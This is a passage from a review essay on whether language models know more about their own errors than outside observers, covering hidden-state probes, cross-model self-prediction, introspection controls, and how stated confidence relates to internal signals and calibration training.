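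Suppose a model correctly answers yes to a known prompt asking whether $5 is between $3 and $8. A new prompt asks whether 12 lira is between 4 and 9. If the model has computed that 12 is over the upper limit, copying that internal result into the known prompt should change the answer to no. *Counterfactual simulation* repeats this with many known prompts and forecasts success on the new prompt if the answers change as expected. *Value probing* takes less computation. It trains a classifier to read the internal result and uses the classifier's certainty as the forecast, since certainty should be low if the model has not clearly computed the result.

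On the price task, the ordinary probe was the best predictor until the researchers changed the currency format. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Predictor | Familiar format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

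Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, which covered five tasks with two such changes each. In one task, the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. When the researchers used names from another language, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.61, while counterfactual simulation stayed above 0.99. Value probing was less dependable. On factual questions, where researchers understand the model's method less well, it scored only 0.60 even in the familiar format.

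Counterfactual simulation comes closer to detecting a correctness signal than a forecast from the question alone does, because it tests whether the model carried out a step that a right answer requires. But Huang and colleagues did not compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so the scores could still partly reflect which questions are hard. The check also runs outside the model and requires generating output, so it does not strictly forecast success before the answer.

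The method also solves a narrower problem than transfer from trivia to word problems, because only the task's presentation changes. Researchers must already know roughly how the model solves the task, so checkable tasks with simple algorithms, such as addition, are good candidates.

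## Whether a model knows more about its errors than an outside observer

Most of the predictors described so far show only that a model's success is predictable. To test whether a model has privileged self-knowledge, researchers compare a predictor built on that model's hidden states with one built on another model's hidden states or on the text alone.

A single comparison can mislead, because one model may be better at predicting everything. Running the test in both directions removes this problem. Let *s*(A, B) be the score when a predictor built on model A forecasts whether model B is right. Then

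self-advantage = ½ × [*s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B) − *s*(A, B) − *s*(B, A)].

If A is the better predictor, *s*(A, A) and *s*(A, B) both rise, so that advantage cancels out. The effect also cancels out if B's errors are easier for both models to predict. For the two models that Kadavath and colleagues trained on different text, the self-advantage in AUROC was 0.013.

### Two large models that predict each other

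Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the test on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Each model learned from about 10,000 examples to predict its own correctness, and separately to predict the other's. In one version the predictor was given only the question, and in another it was also given the answer. A judge model with access to the answer key marked the answers, so the labels are less certain than those from a checkable task.

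| Model whose success is predicted | Predictor | AUROC without the answer | AUROC with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

The self-advantage is about 0.01 without the answer and −0.02 with it. Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy, which was also nearly equal. Without the answer, Llama forecast its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen forecast Llama's with 78.2%. AUROC is the better evidence here because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always forecasting success would be about as accurate.

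When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than its own. This is unsurprising, because a model that has learned a false fact will tend both to give it as an answer and to mark it as correct, while another model may have learned the correct fact. This puts self-prediction at a disadvantage, so the version with answers could miss a small private signal.

Training might also have obscured such a signal, so Xiao and colleagues tested five smaller models as predictors without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, but it predicted itself less well than it predicted any other model.

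Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness better when it was also trained on other models' records. They trained one copy on the records of eight models, including Qwen3-8B, and another on Qwen3-8B's record alone. The first predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for the second. The first copy also reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini. Much of what predicts errors is evidently common to many models.

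### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this overlap can hide private information. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions, and a probe on the second model's hidden states perfectly predicts whether that model will succeed. The same probe predicts the first model's success with 80% accuracy, without using any information specific to the first model. A probe on the first model's own states might do no better, even if it detects private information.

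They therefore compared the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because training only on the disagreements would have taught the outside probe to predict the opposite of its own model's result. The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Each probe took its input from the last token of the question, before the model answered.

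Across all the factual questions, only Gemma's own states predicted its errors better than other models' states did. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors, which suggests that Gemma represents the questions better in general. On questions where the models disagreed, own states were the better predictor for all three models on all three sets of factual questions. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

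In a second experiment, Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on a model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers:

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
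| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

The factual advantage is small, and the probes that have it are weak. Ashuach and colleagues also report each gap as a share of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, which implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and the probe of Gemma's own states about 0.53. By the same calculation, the own-state probes scored roughly 0.5 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements.

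Choosing only disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example of 100 questions, the outside probe is right on all 80 agreements and wrong on all 20 disagreements, so random guessing would beat it on those 20. A model's own probe can therefore score higher even if the model's states contain only the difficulty of the question, because the outside probe has learned a rule that gives the wrong answer on the selected questions.

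Ashuach and colleagues considered a different objection, that the disagreements are harder. They replied that greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but the outside probes lost more. This is a reasonable answer to that objection, but the reversed rule would also make the outside probes lose more. A cleaner test would train one probe on the outside model's states and another on both models' states together, then compare them on all the questions.

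The difference between facts and mathematics may have another explanation. The factual answers were at most 32 tokens long and began right after the token that the probe read. By the later layers, the hidden state at that token partly determines the first word of the answer, so a probe on the model's own states may detect what the model is about to say. In mathematics, the next token usually begins a long working and gives little information about the final answer. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew towards the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this pattern to the model retrieving facts from memory, but it would also fit a probe that detects the upcoming answer.

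For this reason, the result for mathematics may not apply to counting. A model that counts without written reasoning answers immediately, as in the factual tasks, but it has to compute the answer, as in mathematics.

### What hidden states add to the text and the output

Text-only predictors nearly matched hidden-state probes in Grewal's work on arithmetic and in Kirin's study of a looped model. An observer who can also see the model's output probabilities, or run it several times, is even harder to outperform.

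Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined most of these sources in one baseline. It included the question, the answer's wording and length, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. They then added a single score from a hidden-state probe and measured

gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline).

In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to give the catalogue number of a described cybersecurity technique or weakness. A program checked each answer and marked it wrong if it contained a number that was not in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong entry would pass. Hidden states added only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama.

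The baseline left little room for improvement, since the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so a predictor may have learned which nonexistent numbers the model tends to invent. Without this baseline for comparison, a probe would have looked impressive while adding almost nothing.

On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were larger, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 (95% interval, 0.026 to 0.052) when Li and colleagues added the full response text to its baseline. The text therefore contained some, but not all, of the information that the hidden states seemed to add.

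Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap with output probability more directly, using probes that predicted how badly a model would do at guessing each next token of ordinary text. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's actual loss was 0.51. Controlling for the model's highest token probability and the size of the hidden state reduced it to 0.29. Across 14 models, the same controls removed 60% of the correlation on average.

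The remaining signal varied widely between models. It was 0.26 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it fell from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 at the end, even though the model had become better at predicting text. Carmichael attributes the differences to architecture and training. Three Pythia runs with the same numbers of layers and attention heads all lost the signal, but no other Pythia model had either number, so it is unclear which of the two matters.

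*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that a probe on Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states predicted whether its answers were correct 25 percentage points more accurately than the best predictor that used only the question. The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions. The margin was about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and nearly the same for a larger Qwen model, so size alone does not explain the difference between Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B.

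The two findings about Llama can both be true. Carmichael's probes predicted errors on the next token of running text, while the PopQA probes predicted whether an answer was right. The PopQA baseline left out the output probabilities, so Llama's hidden states may contain a strong sign of factual errors that an observer could detect equally well from its output. The PopQA study also doesn't compare Llama's hidden states with another model's, so the 25 points are not evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

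The same study found a clearer internal signal for refusals. On the study's own question set, probes separated the questions a model was about to refuse from those it was about to answer wrongly. The probes beat the best question-only predictor by 7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16 for Gemma 2 2B. A refusal is something the model is about to do, so the model's hidden states must contain whatever produces it.

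### Predicting behaviour

The strongest evidence for privileged access also concerns what a model will do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict features of their own answers without writing them first, such as whether their continuation of the sequence 1, 4, 6 would be even or odd, or what the second character of a reply would be. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately and compared the answer with the prediction.

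Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on examples of their own behaviour and of each other's, then tested them on new kinds of prompt. Before this training, the models did little better than naming the most common result for each type of question. After it, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. The advantage in self-prediction averages about 15 percentage points. It can't come from one model being the better predictor, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. More training examples did not close the gap.

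In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorized facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer and then reads off the requested property of that answer. This would give a model an advantage in predicting its answer, but not necessarily in judging whether the answer is correct. A model might correctly predict that it will unscramble *rdnega* as "garned" but have no indication that this answer is wrong. The advantage also disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting the main character of a story the model would write.

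Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. These models are much smaller than GPT-4o, and the claims were of a different kind, so the result limits Binder and colleagues' finding more than it contradicts it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that observers predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of an answer than from one written by another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The model's own explanation may have drawn on internal information, but it could also have helped by showing the model's usual way of reasoning.

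### Labels that the input gives away

Some studies test whether a model can report its own hidden states, rather than only predict its behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined several of them. In one experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to a model's hidden states. They showed the model examples with their group labels and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

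But the groups often reflected the meaning of the sentences. In one version, the researchers derived the groups from a probe for ethical violations, so the model could succeed by identifying which actions were wrong. Singh and colleagues repeated this version with a probe trained on random labels, which removed the connection with ethics. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell to nearly what they would have scored by always naming the more common group.

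Another version used the main directions in which the hidden states varied. A classifier given only the embeddings, before any layer had processed the sentence, matched the models' accuracy. A similar classifier predicted how strongly Gemma 3 27B's hidden states favoured a learned fact over a false one in the prompt. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma itself.

These controls show that success on the original tasks didn't require access to hidden states, but they don't prove that the models lacked that access. Hidden states may vary little from one sentence to the next along a direction trained on random labels, which could make the direction hard to learn from a few examples regardless of what the model can monitor.

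Singh and colleagues did not repeat Binder and colleagues' experiment, and an input-only classifier would be a weaker baseline than the trained outside models used there. Singh and colleagues' other points about the experiment are that training for self-prediction may create an ability the model did not have before, and that working out an answer in advance is ordinary processing that needs no separate monitoring process.

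### A fair test on counting or sorting

Self-knowledge is harder to test on checkable tasks than on trivia, because once a model has answered, anyone can count the items in the list and know for certain whether it was right. So under the strict definition, no model can have privileged self-knowledge about an answer it has already given to such a task. A useful test has to take place before the model answers, or compare the model with an observer of similar ability that cannot run a program.

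Before the model answers, an observer who knows the true count lacks only the number the model will write, so the test becomes one of self-prediction, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment. If the answer is a single token, the last layer's hidden state determines its probability, so a probe there can succeed just by decoding the coming number and comparing it with the count. To show anything more, the probe would have to predict errors better than both the outside observer and the model's output probabilities.

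The seven models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested would suit this experiment because they miscount in different ways. Researchers could compare them on all the lists instead of selecting only those where the models disagree. The observer should also have each model's record of past errors. For example, Qwen2.5-32B did much worse on lists of odd length, so length alone predicts most of its failures.

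Holding the list length fixed removes that clue. Qwen2.5-32B was right on 15 of 20 lists of twelve common words, and a rule based on length would give all 20 the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. We could then test whether a probe on Qwen's own states picks out the five failures better than a probe on Gemma's states for the same lists. Twenty lists are far too few for this comparison, but a program could generate and mark thousands. Testing Gemma's errors in the same way would supply the other half of the self-advantage formula.

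To test the models' states after the answer, researchers would need to hold the written number constant. They could collect lists of eleven and twelve words for which Qwen answered 12, then have both Qwen and Gemma read each list with that answer. Since the answer is always the same, a probe can't identify the errors from it alone. If probes detected Qwen's mistakes better from Qwen's states than from Gemma's, and Gemma's mistakes better from Gemma's states than from Qwen's, it would be hard to explain the result by saying that one model counts better.

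In sorting, most errors are missing or extra items, so the best place to read the hidden states is just before each new item. Both models would receive the original list and the output so far, and each probe would predict whether the next item is correct. The baseline would need the length of the list, the position in the output, any repeated items and the probability of the next token. None of the counting or sorting studies described earlier compares a model with an outside observer in this way.

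## Whether stated confidence tracks the internal signals

Most people who use a language model cannot see its hidden states or output probabilities, so they have to ask it how sure it is. Probes predict errors moderately well, mostly by detecting how hard a question is for the model. Even that information would help users if the model's stated confidence reflected it.

### Two perpendicular directions

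Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, directly compared stated confidence with the internal signals in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their questions came from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They had a model answer each question 50 times and measured its accuracy as the share it got right. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

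Miao and Ungar then trained one linear probe to predict the share of right answers and another to predict the stated rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, R² on test questions reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has information about its chance of success but fails to use it when stating its confidence. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had found something similar for hedged wording, which followed a single direction only moderately related to how much the model's answers varied in meaning.

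A cosine this small is close to what chance would produce, so the probes' weights point in almost unrelated directions. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017.

Their predictions could still agree. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, that are almost equal on every question. A probe that reads only *a* has the weights (1, 0), and a probe that reads only *b* has the weights (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, yet their predictions rise and fall together. For weights *w* and *v*, the correlation between the predictions is

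correlation = *w*ᵀΣ*v* ÷ √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The cosine equals this correlation if all the numbers vary by the same amount and independently of each other, which is not generally true of hidden states.

The two probes also read hidden states from different prompts, one asking for a solution and the other for a rating. In an appendix, Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison on a shared set of hidden states and found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. Deleting the accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the R² for stated confidence, and deleting the confidence directions left 72% to 96% of the R² for accuracy. The strongest correlation between readings from the two sets was 0.40 at one layer and 0.23 to 0.36 at most others. These results show that the two quantities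 are weakly related in the hidden states, and they are better evidence for the separation than the cosine is.

This separation doesn't explain why stated confidence is poor. If a model's ratings have little to do with its accuracy, a probe trained to predict the ratings and a probe trained to predict accuracy will usually make unrelated predictions, whatever the cause. The separation also doesn't show that the model can't use the accuracy signal, because later layers could convert it into another form, as with a count.

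*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a near-zero cosine (0.007) between a probe for a model's verdict on its answer and a probe for how reliably the model retrieves that answer. The paper takes this as evidence that the verdict reflects more than the question's difficulty. A regression in the same study supports that conclusion better. Adding the verdict probe to several other predictors, including retrieval reliability and stated confidence, raised the AUROC for whether the model's second answer was right from 0.915 to 0.934.

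Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship reverses when the model is prompted to rate its chances and solve the problem together. For this test they computed each direction by subtracting one average hidden state from another, such as the average for low ratings from the average for high ones. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, and as low as −0.63 when it did both. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem inflates the model's confidence.

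The timing doesn't fit that explanation, because the combined prompt has the model give its rating first, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal more likely comes from the wording of the prompt or from the model preparing for a different kind of reply.

### Steering the rating towards the probe

Miao and Ungar next tried to make the model's stated confidence match the probe's estimate of accuracy. They first asked the model for confidence ratings under eleven instructions, such as to assume it was probably wrong or to trust its reasoning. For each question, they averaged the hidden states that led to ratings above 75 and subtracted the average for ratings below 25. They then averaged these differences over questions to get a steering direction. Because each subtraction uses hidden states from the same question, the question's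 difficulty cancels out.

Adding a multiple α of this direction while the model wrote its rating changed the rating, which is evidence that the direction causally influences stated confidence. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating was 18% at α = −0.75, 45% without steering and 86% at α = 0.75. The effect was weaker for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, where the same range of α moved the average only from 53% to 64%.

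The full method chooses α separately for each question. For example, if the accuracy probe predicts that Llama will solve a problem 40% of the time, the method interpolates between Llama's average ratings of 37.4% at α = −0.25 and 45.3% at α = 0, which gives α ≈ −0.17. On MATH, the method reduced expected calibration error in all three models. The table also shows SteerConf, an existing method that asks for ratings under cautious and confident prompts and combines them.

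| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE with SteerConf | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

The figures are in percentage points. The gain is large, but the steered model is repeating an external probe's estimate. A program could print that estimate instead, and Miao and Ungar do not report how well calibrated it is without the steering. Each steered figure is also an average of 50 ratings, compared with the model's accuracy over 50 answers. The method therefore estimates how often the model solves a problem like this one, which is information about difficulty.

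### A mistake planted in a chain of sums

A model's stated confidence could also respond to errors in the text the model is working from. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems of two to four steps. One of their problems contains the error 3 + 3 = 6, where the step should be 3 × 3 = 9. Suppose the same error occurs in a problem about a shop that has 3 boxes of 3 pens and sells each pen for $2. The correct total is 9 × $2 = $18. A model that continues from the error will answer $12, but one that detects it can still answer $18.

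The other planted errors added 1 to the result, multiplied it by ten, changed its unit, or replaced a percentage *p* with 100 − *p*. In the pen example, adding 1 gives 10 pens and $20, and multiplying by ten gives 90 pens and $180. The researchers made 1,400 chains from 500 problems and tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without reasoning.

Linear probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every case, but the four models without reasoning never hedged in 258 outputs each. Goel and colleagues report that when they asked for a confidence score, the models gave two extreme values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

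Goel and colleagues interpret the score as a "plausibility filter" on the final output. On this view, a model would be confident in $12 because it is a believable price for some pens, even though a faulty step produced it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiment doesn't test it because they did not compare plausible answers with implausible ones. They also give no figures for the scores or the error rates.

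The probe's success may also have a simpler explanation. A probe on the average of the embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached an AUROC of about 0.91. That average reflects which tokens the text contains, and the model has done no arithmetic at that point, so the unusual numbers and units in the corrupted chains must be enough to identify many of them. Still, probes detected kinds of error that were missing from their training data, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 for results that were off by one. Goel and colleagues compared the probes with measures of output uncertainty, the best of which reached 0.69, but did not train a classifier on the text alone.

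The same probe could not predict the model's behaviour. Among corrupted chains, its AUROC for whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53. Neither a single high reading nor a signal lasting over several steps forecast failure in any model, although the researchers had predicted before running the experiment that the lasting signal would be the better predictor.

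The researchers trained the probe to detect corruption and never trained one to predict failure, so the hidden states may still contain information about failure. The comparison was also difficult, because they counted a chain as a failure only if the model got it wrong with the planted error and right without it. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean chains, so they would probably have got most of the chains that didn't count as failures wrong even without the planted error.

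Attempts to act on the probe's warnings support the same conclusion. In one attempt, the model redid the previous step whenever the probe flagged a chain. In Qwen2.5-3B, this corrected 21 wrong answers out of 65 chains and spoiled 16 right ones. Adding an instruction to recheck changed none of the 65. The planted error was evidently only one of several reasons the models failed, so a probe that detects it does not necessarily detect whether the answer will be wrong.

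### Output probability across thirty models

Output probability is a more natural source for stated confidence than a probe, because the model computes it for every answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares stated confidence with output probability in 30 open models, using eight tasks with fixed answer options, including grammar judgements and exam questions, and two with free answers. On the fixed-option tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to that option.

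A single score can obscure the differences between association, agreement in magnitude and calibration. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three answers and states confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The association is perfect because both sets of numbers rise together, but the magnitudes disagree because each stated confidence is 0.3 above the model's assigned probability. Calibration depends on which answers are right. If all three are wrong, both sets of numbers are badly calibrated.

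Across individual answers, the average correlation between stated confidence and output probability was 0.135. The correlation was 0.48 when both measures were averaged within each combination of model, task and prompt. Models and tasks with high output probabilities therefore tend to have high stated confidence too, but this pattern is little help in deciding which of a model's answers to trust.

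Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made calibration worse. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.287 for the tuned models and 0.191 for their base versions. The correlation between stated confidence and output probability was 0.172 for the tuned models and 0.118 for the base models, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. After tuning, a model's stated confidence can therefore track its output probabilities at least as well as before and still be further from its actual accuracy.

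The association is weak partly because of a lack of variation. If a model rates nearly every answer 9, its ratings barely distinguish one answer from another, and the output probabilities of large tuned models also cluster near 1. Settings with more varied ratings had higher correlations but also larger gaps between the ratings and the output probabilities.

The association was stronger on trivia questions with free-form answers, where Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with how closely five sampled answers agreed in meaning. Correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 in ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models. For nine of the ten models, the correlation was higher than in the base version. Stated confidence can also be useful without being calibrated. When the researchers took 16 answers from GPT-4.1-nano on the fixed-option tasks and chose the most common one, accuracy was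 73.1%. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%.

The tone of the prompt changed stated confidence more easily than it changed anything else. In this comparison, the researchers added a few words of praise, criticism or nonsense before the question, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster, but no prompt asked for boldness.

| Text added before the question | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with output probability |
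|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.178 |

All three additions, even criticism, raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to output probability. Asking a model to report the probabilities from its final layer had no significant effect on either measure, so asking directly for the internal signal is evidently not enough to obtain it.

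### Three ways of asking

If a remark about a toaster can shift the ratings, the ratings in the studies so far may reflect the prompts as much as the models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this objection on five Qwen2.5 models, using factual questions and math problems. They asked the models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. Before collecting the results, they committed to requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats.

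The correlations were far lower. They were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and decisions, and 0.247 between labels and decisions.

The decision to answer or pass allows a sharper comparison, because its scoring implies a minimum confidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2, and a pass scored 0. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

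*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2,

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A model that really had a 90% chance would expect 0.7 points and should always answer. The models gave numbers of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet in 26.8% of those cases they passed when they had the option.

Some of the disagreement arises because 87% of the numerical ratings are 90 or above, and ratings that vary so little can hardly correlate strongly with anything. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the three formats draw on different information inside the model, but they do show that results from one format may not apply to another. For example, Miao and Ungar's steering direction came from numerical ratings made before solving a problem, so it might not affect a decision to pass.

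Recalibration can also make an uninformative signal look good. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted each signal to match observed accuracy and compared them on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies between answers with high and low confidence.

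| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score because its values stay close to the average accuracy and differ little between right and wrong answers. This is a reason for caution about the low ECEs that other studies report after adjusting stated confidence.

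The same caution applies to the probe's lead over stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the question. At the earliest layer where each probe became useful, it failed to beat the classifier in 12 of 24 tests, including 9 of the 11 on factual questions. At least in those layers, the internal signal that stated confidence misses can largely be predicted from the question's wording.

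### Training a model to state its success rate

Better prompts have had limited success, so some researchers train models to state their confidence more accurately. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, started with Gemma 3 4B, which rated its confidence in nearly every trivia answer close to the maximum. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes of its hidden states reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

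Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and counted the right answers. That count set the target confidence for training, from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten. The targets depend on an answer key, so they measure the model's success rate, not just its consistency. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, the target is 5%.

Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. Training on these questions clearly failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the preregistered criteria for stopping.

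The filter had removed almost every example of low confidence. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could fit them by stating 95% every time. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which the registered plan did not include, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, so practice with the format alone does not explain the gain.

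On 1,000 new questions, the rescued model almost always stated one of two confidence levels. It stated 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. Its confidence is therefore useful for ranking answers, but it is poorly calibrated because both confidence levels are too extreme by about 18 percentage points. Accuracy was 49.7%, about the same as with the filter, which suggests that training on false answers was not the main reason for the drop.

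In the training data, 85% of the questions had either no right answers or ten. The model could therefore have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right without monitoring any particular attempt. On multiple-choice exam questions, which were not in the training data, its AUROC was only 0.616. The shuffled control scored 0.523 on those questions, but just 66 of its 498 replies were readable, so the comparison is weak.

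A probe can supply the training targets instead. *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli's follow-up, takes this approach after finding that probes reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of eight models whose stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models that reason before answering. In one example, Qwen3-14B said with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, when the right answer is Glasgow. A probe gave York 66%, so the researchers replaced 85 with 66 throughout the reply and used the edited reply as training text.

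Training the model on 10,000 such replies to trivia questions reduced its average ECE on three other sets of factual questions from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the share of right answers, as Cacioli did, reduced it only to 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend on information already in the model's hidden states, whereas the share of right answers also depends on factors outside those states.

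The trained confidence still depends more on the question than on the particular attempt. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65. Using the probe's average score for a question as the target for every attempt at it worked slightly better than giving each attempt its own target, and reduced the ECE to 0.099.

Training also did not help with consistent mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67, and the trained model's confidence also stayed high. Consistent mistakes may be easier to flag in counting, where they often follow a visible pattern. For instance, training on marked examples could teach Qwen2.5-32B to state low confidence on lists of odd length.

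## How stated confidence is formed and whether models act on it

Training can change the confidence a model states, but that doesn't explain how the model arrives at a rating. The model might judge its answer only when a user asks for its confidence, using the question and answer. Or it might judge the answer while processing it and retrieve that judgement when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments designed to distinguish these accounts.

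The experiments mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating. If that state controls the rating, the model formed at least part of its judgement before the request.

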